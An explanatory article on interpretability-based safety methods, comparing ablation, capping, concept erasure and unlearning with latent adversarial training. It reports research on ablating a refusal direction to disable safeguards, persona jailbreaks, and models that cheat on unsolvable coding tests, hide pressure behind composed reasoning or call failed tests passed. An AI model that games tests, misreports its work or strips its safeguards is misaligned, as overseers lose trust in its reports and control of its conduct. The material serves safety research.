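# Removing internal representations versus training behavior that holds while they are active

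## What is being compared?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes many intermediate numbers before each token. Some patterns in those numbers correlate with recognizable things, such as a topic, a request that looks harmful or a task that is going badly. When such a pattern pushes a model towards bad behavior, developers can delete or weaken it, or they can leave it at full strength and train the model to behave well anyway.

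### Activations, directions and active states

A model's activations are the numbers it computes inside each layer for each token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. For one token, it holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so an experimenter who changes the stream at one point changes what every later layer receives.

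A list of numbers is also a point in a space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The most common way to find such a direction is to average the model's activations on texts that have the concept, average them on texts that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. For example, if each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average was (4, 2) for stories about tasks going badly and (1, 2) for stories about tasks going well, the difference would be (3, 0), so the direction would run along the first coordinate. A new activation of (3, 7) would lie 3 units along it. The 7 would reflect something else, perhaps the topic.

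The result depends on what goes into the second average. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives two ways to build a "lower-case" direction in a toy vocabulary of lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. One contrasts lower-case strings with upper-case strings only, and the other contrasts them with a random mix of upper-case and Greek. These directions can differ, so a concept's direction is always relative to some contrast.

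Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a version of this method on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. To check that the resulting vectors tracked meaning rather than wording, they changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading on the "afraid" vector rose and the reading on the "calm" vector fell.

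A state is active to the degree that the model's activations lie far along its direction, whatever the cause. The cause can be an input, or an experimenter who adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs ($h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$), which researchers call steering. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives an example from coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. Activation along the "desperate" vector began low, rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering with the vector raised the rate of cheating, so the state helped cause it. These results do not imply that the model feels desperate. An active state also need not last. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors mostly track,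 token by token, whichever emotion is relevant to the current text.

### The two approaches

Removal means any method that deletes a representation, weakens it or makes it unreadable, either in the running model or in its weights (the parameters that training adjusts). Ablation is the bluntest method for a running model, and it sets the component along a direction to zero. For a direction $r$ of length 1, the rule is $x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, which turns (3, 7) into (0, 7) in the example above. Steering can instead subtract a fixed amount, and activation capping changes the component only when it exceeds a threshold. Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills.

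Training under activation means switching on the unwanted state and training the model to give good outputs while it is active. If $f$ computes the model's activations at some layer and $g$ turns them into output, ordinary training adjusts the weights until $g(f(x))$ is close to the desired answer. Training under activation does the same for $g(f(x) + \delta)$, where $\delta$ pushes the activations towards the unwanted state. This push may be in a known direction, or it may be the worst one an adversary can find within a size limit, as in latent adversarial training (LAT). After training, the push is removed and the model keeps its changed weights.

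Training a model to stop showing a state in its text differs from both approaches. Anthropic warns that training against emotional expression may leave the underlying representation in place and teach the model to mask it. In its experiments, steering a model towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

Removal aims for a model that does not encode a concept, while training with the representation active aims for one that does not act on the concept in the wrong way. This distinction between not encoding a concept and not relying on it is central to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender and still give the same score whatever the gender is.

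Training a network not to use a representation can remove the representation instead, though. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of birds and penalized it for using the background. Land and water backgrounds stayed distinguishable inside the network under one form of the penalty, but under another they became indistinguishable because the network no longer encoded the background. Switching a state on by hand partly prevents this, since the layers after the intervention receive the state whatever the earlier layers do.

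Some methods mix both approaches. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added latent adversarial training (LAT) to three unlearning methods, so that training aimed at deletion while an adversary tried to restore the unwanted behavior. Preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's direction during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, is also hard to classify as either approach.

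### Knowledge, dispositions and safeguards

The better approach depends a good deal on the target. When the target is knowledge, the usual example is hazardous biology. A developer would prefer the model not to have this knowledge at all, and little of the model's good conduct depends on it, apart from its handling of closely related, legitimate biology. But it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Sheshadri and colleagues started from evidence that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) largely suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them.

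Dispositions and passing states are harder cases because they often carry information. One example is the model's persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play a wide range of characters from a list of 275 roles. They defined an axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activation and the average over the characters. Activations along this axis showed that models drifted from their usual character in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in ones that pressed them to reflect on their own processes. Other examples are pressure from repeated failure and awareness of being tested, meaning an internal representation of the current conversation as an evaluation. Such states can have bad effects even when they are accurate, as when the task really is failing or the conversation really is a test.

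Refusal is a safeguard that developers want to keep, so in this case removal is what an attacker does. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that ablating one direction largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests. This result belongs in the comparison because it shows how fragile a behavior is when it depends mostly on one direction, and because the ablated state gives developers a perturbation to train against. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, describe defenses that put the model into the condition where it would comply and train it to refuse anyway. They also object that perturbing a single refusal direction mostly produces plain compliance, which is a narrow sample of the ways real attacks succeed.

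Ablation can break a behavior without acting on the mechanism that ordinarily produces it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models (2026)* uses the same kind of intervention to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but does not treat the result as proof that the direction causally mediates refusal.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent is stuck on a task. Let $p$ be how far its activations lie along a direction that represents pressure, and let $q$ be the strength of a second, weaker trace of the same pressure that this direction doesn't capture. The agent cheats if $p + 0.5q$ exceeds 2, and it reports that the task is failing if $p$ exceeds 1. If $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, then without any intervention $p + 0.5q = 3.5$, so the agent both cheats and reports the failure.

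Removal sets $p$ to 0. The score drops to 0.5 and the cheating stops, but so does the failure report, which depended on the same number. Training under activation leaves $p$ at 3 and lowers the weight that the cheating rule gives it, from 1 to 0.2. The score is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1. The agent does not cheat, and it still reports the failure. Each fix has a breaking point:

| Case | Cheating score (limit 2) | Cheats? | Reports failure? |
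|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, $p=3$, $q=1$ | 3.5 | yes | yes |
| $p$ deleted, $q=1$ | 0.5 | no | no |
| $p$ deleted, $q=5$ | 2.5 | yes | no |
| Weight on $p$ cut to 0.2, $p=3$, $q=1$ | 1.1 | no | yes |
| Weight on $p$ cut to 0.2, $p=9$, $q=1$ | 2.3 | yes | yes |

After deletion, the agent cheats again once $q$ passes 4, without reporting any trouble. After training, with $q$ still at 1, it cheats again once $p$ passes 7.5, and it does report trouble. This contrast comes partly from the setup, since the report depends only on $p$ and the training happened to leave that rule unchanged. The trained agent also tolerates a smaller rise in $q$, and with $p$ at 3 it cheats once $q$ passes 2.8. To prevent cheating at $p = 9$, training would have to reduce the weight to about 0.17, which is unlikely unless the trainer pushed $p$ that high.

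Capping $p$, a milder form of removal, works better here than deletion. A cap of 1.2 gives a score of 1.7, which stops the cheating, and 1.2 is still enough to trigger the report. But only caps between 1 and 1.5 do both, and a developer would have to know that range.

Both halves of the example have counterparts in real networks. For the second trace, Fel and colleagues applied a standard linear erasure method to the background signal in their bird classifier. Linear detectors at that layer fell close to chance (0.44 for the original and 0.59 for a retrained one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A nonlinear detector still scored above 0.98, and the linear detectors recovered within two layers. The erasure had equalized the two groups' average activations but left a difference in how the activations spread around those averages, and later layers converted that difference back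 into a form that linear detectors could read. This was a vision model, but the mechanism isn't specific to images.

The lost report in the example resembles a result in *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), where strongly subtracting a "task going badly" direction stopped one language model's cheating but also led it to describe failed tests as passed. The sharp cutoffs are the least realistic part of the example, since in their account pressure makes cheating more likely but does not trigger it at a fixed level.

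### Four tests

Robustness is how well the good behavior holds when someone tries to break it, either through the prompt or by changing the activations directly. In the example, it is how far $p$ or $q$ must move before cheating returns. A fix can be robust along the direction its designers had in mind and weak along another, so a robustness figure means little without the attack used to measure it.

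Reversibility is how easily the old behavior can be restored. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can switch it off at once if it turns out badly. This is a liability when an outsider has the weights, because they can run the model without steering. For methods that change the weights, reversibility is usually measured by relearning, the recovery of unlearned knowledge after a small amount of further training.

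Capability loss includes over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and unintended changes in behavior, as well as lower exam scores. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three small models on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then measured the behaviors it had not targeted. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Social behaviors, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgments changed most, by over 10% in one model. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed these larger changes.

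The last test is what the model does once the protection fails, and whether anyone can tell. The model ends up cheating in both the third and fifth rows of the table, but the user is told that something is wrong in only one of them.

Few experiments test both approaches under the same conditions. *When Do Model Internals Help? (2026)* notes that earlier comparisons examined properties such as robustness and persistence separately, and did not directly compare how steering and behavioral training affect compliance with harmful requests. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that used different models and different attacks, so a difference between two results may be due as much to the setup as to the method.

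## How is a representation removed or suppressed?

Methods of removal range from small edits to a running model to retraining that changes what the model computes.

### Editing activations while the model runs

The simplest operations all act on one number, the projection $p = h \cdot v$ of an activation $h$ onto a direction $v$ of length 1:

- Subtraction takes off a fixed amount $s$: $h' = h - s\,v$, so $p' = p - s$.
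- Ablation takes off whatever is there: $h' = h - p\,v$, so $p' = 0$.
- Capping takes off only the excess over a threshold $\tau$: $h' = h - \max(0,\, p - \tau)\,v$, so $p' = \min(p, \tau)$.

For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, which gives $p = 7$. Subtracting 4 units of $v$ leaves (2.6, 1.8), with a projection of 3. Ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0. A cap at 3 gives the same result as the subtraction. The difference between these two shows up on tokens where the state is weak or absent:

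| Projection before | Subtract 4 | Ablate | Cap at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −5 | 0 | −1 |

Subtraction pushes ordinary tokens towards the opposite state. Ablation removes all variation along the direction by setting the projection to zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value. If the projection averages 2 on ordinary text, then 0 is unusual. Capping leaves ordinary tokens unchanged. Each operation directly changes the projection only at the layers and tokens where it runs, and later layers can add the same signal back.

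Capping comes from the work of Lu and colleagues on the assistant axis, where it worked in the other direction. Their axis points towards the default assistant, so trouble shows up as a projection that is too low, and their formula sets a minimum:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $\tau = 3$, an activation at 1 moves up to 3 and one at 7 stays where it is. Replacing min with max gives the upper limit used above. To choose $\tau$, the researchers took projections from 912,000 samples of the model answering as itself or in character, and tried four percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability, and is roughly where the assistant's average response lies. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based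 jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss across four capability benchmarks. This result is from the best setting in their search, so the reduction might be somewhat smaller in a fresh test.

A threshold also depends on the data used to calibrate it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary activations lie below the English minimum, capping raises them even when the model has not drifted.

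Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used an upper cap against reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task's checks without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with deliberately garbled tests. Their direction contrasts passages where the model hacked with passages where it declined to. The contrast matters because both kinds of passage mark a moment of decision, and the separate directions for hacking and declining overlapped (cosine similarity 0.35, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Projections onto the contrast direction were especially volatile shortly before a hack, so a cap suits them better than a constant push. Capping and similar threshold-based edits reduced hacking considerably without a comparable loss of coherence or capability.

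Uniform steering generally seems to do more damage than selective steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tested three ways to steer models towards honesty while a malicious system prompt instructed them to deceive. One added the same vector to every token, and the other two moved only the tokens on the wrong side of a decision boundary. All three raised honesty in Llama-3.3-70B to between about 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale, but the uniform method degraded capabilities most and made long conversations more repetitive.

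Developers can also build an ablation into the model by zeroing the weights that feed a dimension and those that read from it. This is safe only if nothing else uses the dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained tiny networks to compress a color into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it, with red placed along a known dimension. Suppressing red at runtime disrupted the reconstruction of red and left six other test colors intact. Zeroing the weights disrupted cyan, the opposite of red, as badly as red (reconstruction errors of 0.34 and 0.33). Training the network to keep other colors off that dimension fixed the problem. Language models usually have no dimensions reserved in this way, so developers have to work with whatever layout training produced.

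### Erasing a concept from a layer

Ablation needs a direction, and a concept may be readable along more than one. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), handles this by repetition. The developer trains a linear classifier, which bases its decision on a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, to detect the concept. The next step deletes the directions that the classifier uses and trains a new classifier on what remains. This continues until new classifiers do no better than chance. The final edit multiplies all the projections together:

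$$P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_1)}\, P_{N(W_0)}$$

Here $N(W_i)$, the null space of classifier $i$, contains everything that the classifier ignores.

When *LEACE* (2023) used INLP to remove part of speech from BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common category. Much of this deletion may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. The method, Mean Projection, deletes the difference between the two groups' averages, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which steering researchers also use to find a direction.

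A theorem in *LEACE* explains why one projection is enough. For activations $X$ and class labels $Z$, the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of $Z$ from $X$ beats a constant guess, under any convex loss (a family of penalties that includes the standard ones for training classifiers).
- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every component of $X$ has zero covariance with every component of $Z$.

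The main step of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss under a convex loss function is therefore at least as high as it would be if every activation equaled its class average. If all the class averages are the same, the predictor's output at those averages is also the same, so it does no better than a constant guess.

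So deleting the difference in averages already hides a two-class concept from linear predictors at that layer. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest edit with the same guarantee:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ extracts the part that covaries with the concept, $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$. The formula needs only averages and covariances, so it requires no iterative training.

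The whitening in LEACE lets it change activations less than ablation does. For example, suppose activations have an average of zero, the first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Suppose also that the two classes differ on average only in the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE turns it into (2, 2), because it replaces the first coordinate with the best linear guess from the second coordinate, and the second coordinate carries no linear trace of the concept. Both edits meet the guarantee, but the average squared change is 2 for ablation and 1 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablation and LEACE are the same when the activations are centered and whitened.

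The guarantee is exact, but it covers less than the phrase "no linear classifier can detect it" suggests. If activations without the concept all sit at 0 along some direction, while 90% of those with it sit at −1 and 10% at +9, both averages are 0, so standard training of a linear classifier finds nothing to use. Yet a cutoff at −0.5 correctly sorts 95% of a balanced sample, and a nonlinear rule that checks whether the value is 0 sorts all of it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal, as measured by how well it ranks pairs of examples.

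Erasing a concept over a whole dataset can also leave it readable within parts of the dataset. For instance, a model's activations for women and men might differ in one direction among nurses and in the opposite direction among surgeons. The two differences cancel in the overall average, but anyone who knows the occupation can still read the gender from the activations.

In *LEACE*, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender from the text representations cut the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their true profession from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158, although linear classifiers could no longer recover gender from them. This may be because the gap compares women and men within each profession, and erasing gender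 across the whole dataset does not guarantee that it is erased within each profession.

Later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear erasure method leaves behind. In the bird classifier that Fel and colleagues studied, the erased background came back within two layers for this reason. One response is to erase the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The erasures are fitted in layer order because each one changes the next layer's input. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Scrubbing thus removed something the model was using, but the guarantee at each layer still covers only linear predictors. *LEACE* conjectures that, in general, no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear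 predictor without doing damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### Training the weights to scramble a representation

Unlearning methods that act on representations have a different aim. They retrain the weights so that, on chosen subjects, the activations become useless to later layers. The best-known one is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It needs a "forget" set of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of other text. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU pushes activations on forget text towards one fixed random target and holds activations on retain text where they were:

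$$L = \| M(x_f) - c\,u \|^2 + \alpha\, \| M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \|^2$$

$M$ and $M_0$ give the activations of the retrained and original models at one layer. The random vector $u$ has length 1, $c$ sets the target's distance from zero, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the retain text.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe an early form with a less arbitrary target. They took the model's activations on a prompt that calls it a novice in some hazardous field, subtracted those on a prompt that calls it an expert, and pushed activations in the resulting direction. They computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. They measured the effect with their benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, where guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on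 cybersecurity, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on a general knowledge test. Linear classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations recovered the answers only slightly better than chance.

An automated attack to extract an answer from an unlearned version of Yi-34B, a larger model, produced gibberish. The same attack had quickly succeeded against the original model. The test used only one question from each of two fields.

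Such training probably doesn't delete the knowledge. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, suggest that the random target adds noise to the residual stream, which hides the knowledge from later layers. They compared two ways of retraining Zephyr-7B on forget text, one that adds a vector to the activations and one that projects a vector out. Adding a random vector cut the score on hazardous questions from 54.4% to 25.6%, while projecting out a random direction cut it only to 50.2%. This difference would be expected if the added noise causes the drop. A random direction is almost certainly unrelated to any given concept. By the paper's bound, the chance that its cosine similarity with a fixed concept direction exceeds 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is below three in a billion. Projecting it out therefore removes almost nothing the model uses, but adding a large enough multiple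 of it can obscure everything else in the activations.

When Dang and colleagues used a direction for truthfulness as the target instead of adding noise, hazardous knowledge scores fell almost as far, to 28.2%, and accuracy on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. So the target also affects the model's behavior in areas unrelated to the forgotten subject. With either target, much of the network that held the knowledge may be intact, which is one reason to expect that further training could restore the knowledge.

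Representation rerouting applies the same idea to harmful output in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced it as a way to interrupt a model partway through a harmful answer. Instead of choosing a target, the loss penalizes any remaining resemblance to the original activations:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(M_0(x_s),\, M(x_s))\big)$$

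The rerouting loss is the cosine similarity between the original activation and the new one, with a ReLU that turns negative values into 0. If the original activation was (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the loss is 0.96. If the new one is (4, −3), the two are perpendicular and the loss is 0, so training doesn't push them further apart. A retain loss like RMU's preserves the model's activations on ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until both count equally.

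A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the state that needs rerouting. To produce that state, Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, so that nothing triggered a refusal. For Llama-3-8B, they also included refusals in the retain set. A plain harmful request should still get an ordinary refusal, and the circuit breaker should act only if an attack gets past the refusal.

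When the method acts, the model's internal state moves towards incoherent or refusal-like regions and the harmful answer breaks off. In one example, the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, and activations from layer 10 onward changed sharply while the model was still processing those words. The activation vectors also often grew much longer, although the training loss does not depend on their length. This growth resembles the flooding that Dang and colleagues describe. Developers can detect these changes, stop the output and show the user a clear message instead of broken text. Across ten kinds of test, most of them attacks, average compliance with harmful requests fell by 87% in a Mistral model and 90% in Llama-3-8B.

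Neither loss comes with a theorem like LEACE's. Training makes activations useless on text resembling the forget set or the harmful answers, and how far this effect extends has to be measured. Zou and colleagues found that protection against a category of harm depended largely on how similar that category was to the ones used in training. The model can also get worse on harmless text that resembles the forget set. Li and colleagues' method largely preserved knowledge of college biology but removed knowledge of introductory virology.

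### Why one deletion may not be enough

Deleting one direction can stop a behavior while leaving most of the representation behind it intact. Refusal is the best-studied case. Arditi and colleagues could largely switch it off by ablating one direction, but later work found that more than one direction controls it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested. A cone here is a set of directions built from a few perpendicular ones, and every direction in the set controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though those for related kinds clustered together, and several components of refusal remained after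 ablation.

These findings are compatible with the earlier one because breaking a behavior only requires removing one part it depends on, while removing the representation requires finding all the parts. This makes it easier for an attacker to disable a safeguard than for a developer to delete a bad disposition, since any part the developer misses may be enough to drive the behavior on some inputs.

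The rest of the network can also compensate for a deletion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair, and it happens immediately, without further training.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how much that score falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair across several model families. It varied widely between tokens and was usually incomplete, though sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

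Some of it comes from a mundane source. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that is left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after, and $D$ is the change in the head's own contribution, the score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{score} + \frac{S}{S'} \times D$$

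With a score of 15, a shrinkage that makes $S/S' = 1.02$, and $D = -0.5$, the change is 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling undoes more than half of the deletion's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part of self-repair comes from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is gone.

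Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that those canceling neurons point to it. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they turned it down gradually from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its reverse ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. The contributions followed straight lines:

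$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope works against the verdict in the intact model. With own = 1 and $\gamma = -3$, for example, it contributes −2 at normal strength and +1 once the signal is gone. On this account, the contribution changes because the deletion removes the signal the component was opposing, not because the model detects the damage or switches on a backup. The researchers could also roughly predict the strength of each coupling from the weights alone.

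The evidence comes mainly from one simple task, and from components the researchers chose for visibly writing words for truth or falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the balance of causes probably varies with the setting. Most self-repair experiments also delete a head, a neuron or a layer. Ablating a direction at every layer prevents later components from restoring it, though they can still push the output the same way through other directions.

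### Finer targets

Deleting a direction also removes any other information encoded along it. Sparse autoencoders offer smaller targets for removal. Each is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from many thousands, and researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts can be removed more precisely through autoencoder features than through neurons. On a part-of-speech task, about 38% of the most active neurons in Gemma-2-2B were common to all four categories, against about 18% of the most active features in one of its autoencoders. They then suppressed one concept at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on that concept with the average loss on the others. Switching off features completely did better than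 switching off neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons, about what chance would give. With partial suppression, features did better in 38 of 40 comparisons under one method and in all 40 under another.

The method that won 38 reduces each activation in proportion to the probability that it comes from the unwanted concept. If a feature's current value is three times as likely under that concept as under the only alternative, the probability is 0.75, and the method keeps a quarter of the value. When the two concepts produce quite different values, the method removes nearly all of the unwanted concept's values and little of the other's. Complete deletion removes both, which would explain why it gained so little from the finer features. Capping has a similar advantage over ablation, since it also treats strong and weak activations differently.

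*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes unlearning by holding chosen features at set values under certain conditions. According to the paper, RMU's weight changes are hard to interpret and its retraining takes a lot of compute, and this method avoids both problems.

Even the best features will not fully separate what a developer wants to remove from what they want to keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that hazardous and harmless texts from the same field activate heavily overlapping regions, which makes selective unlearning harder. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to break refusal down and found a core of features shared across types of refusal, along with features specific to each type that shaped the refusal's style. A developer who deleted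 features from that core to stop a model from refusing unclear requests would probably also weaken its refusal of dangerous ones.

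## How is a model trained to behave well while a harmful state is active?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses an automated search to look for changes to the model's activations that cause bad behavior, and trains the model to behave well while each change is applied. Deleting the disposition instead would work only if the developer found every part of it that can cause the bad behavior.

### One round of training

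LAT begins by splitting the model at some layer into the $f$ and $g$ introduced earlier, so that its output on a prompt $x$ is $g(f(x))$. Let $y$ be the desired answer, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, which is high when the model gives $y$ a low probability. Each round has three steps:

1. Run $f$ on the prompt to get its activations.
2. Search for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most when added to these activations. The search moves $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shrinks it back to size $\epsilon$ if it has grown too large, and repeats.
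3. Keep $\delta$ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The next round needs a new search, because the old $\delta$ may no longer be the most damaging one once the weights have changed. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the whole procedure as a single objective, in which $\theta$ stands for the weights:

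$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximization is the search, which researchers call the adversary, and the outer minimization is the training. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but changes the input, so its loss is $\mathcal{L}(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)), y_i)$. This is awkward for a language model because its input is a sequence of separate tokens, which can't be shifted slightly in some direction the way activations can.

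The coding agent from the earlier example can illustrate a round. It cheats if $p + 0.5q$ exceeds 2, where $p$ and $q$ are two traces of pressure. On an easy task with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, its score is 1. Because the score is a weighted sum, the change of size $\epsilon$ that raises it most points along the weight vector, here (1, 0.5). It raises the score by $\epsilon$ times the vector's length, which is about 1.12. With $\epsilon = 1$, the adversary moves the activations to about (1.39, 1.45) and the score to 2.12, so the agent cheats. Training then lowers both weights, say to 0.6 and 0.4, and the worst change of size 1 now raises the score to only 1.42.

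The adversary found the second trace, $q$, with no prior information that it mattered. But the protection only covers changes up to size 1.8. When the agent is stuck on an impossible task, with $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, its activations lie 2.5 units from where the search started. Its score is then 2.2, and it still cheats.

The adversary's changes still need a size limit, because without one the adversary could overwrite the activations with nonsense, and no choice of weights would recover the right answer. Casper and colleagues also kept the changed activations within the range seen in the current training batch, to reduce the risk of moving into an irrelevant part of the space. Because some neurons vary much more than others, they tried measuring the size of a change relative to each neuron's usual variation, but this made no clear difference.

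### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Casper and colleagues use an untargeted adversary, meaning one that lowers the probability of the desired answer in whatever way works best. They wanted a defense against failures that developers have not anticipated, so they gave the adversary no example of a failure.

To check that the search itself was useful, they also trained models under random changes of the same size. They scored each method on its tradeoff between accuracy on normal data and robustness to attacks missing from training. In an image classifier tested on 18 kinds of such attacks, LAT improved this tradeoff by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. In a language model that flags descriptions of injuries, the advantage was 1.1%, and LAT did not beat random changes at every point of the tradeoff. The advantage may be smaller partly because their version of ordinary adversarial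 training for text changed the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, which is already close to LAT.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted adversary, which raises the probability of a specific bad answer $\tilde{y}$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

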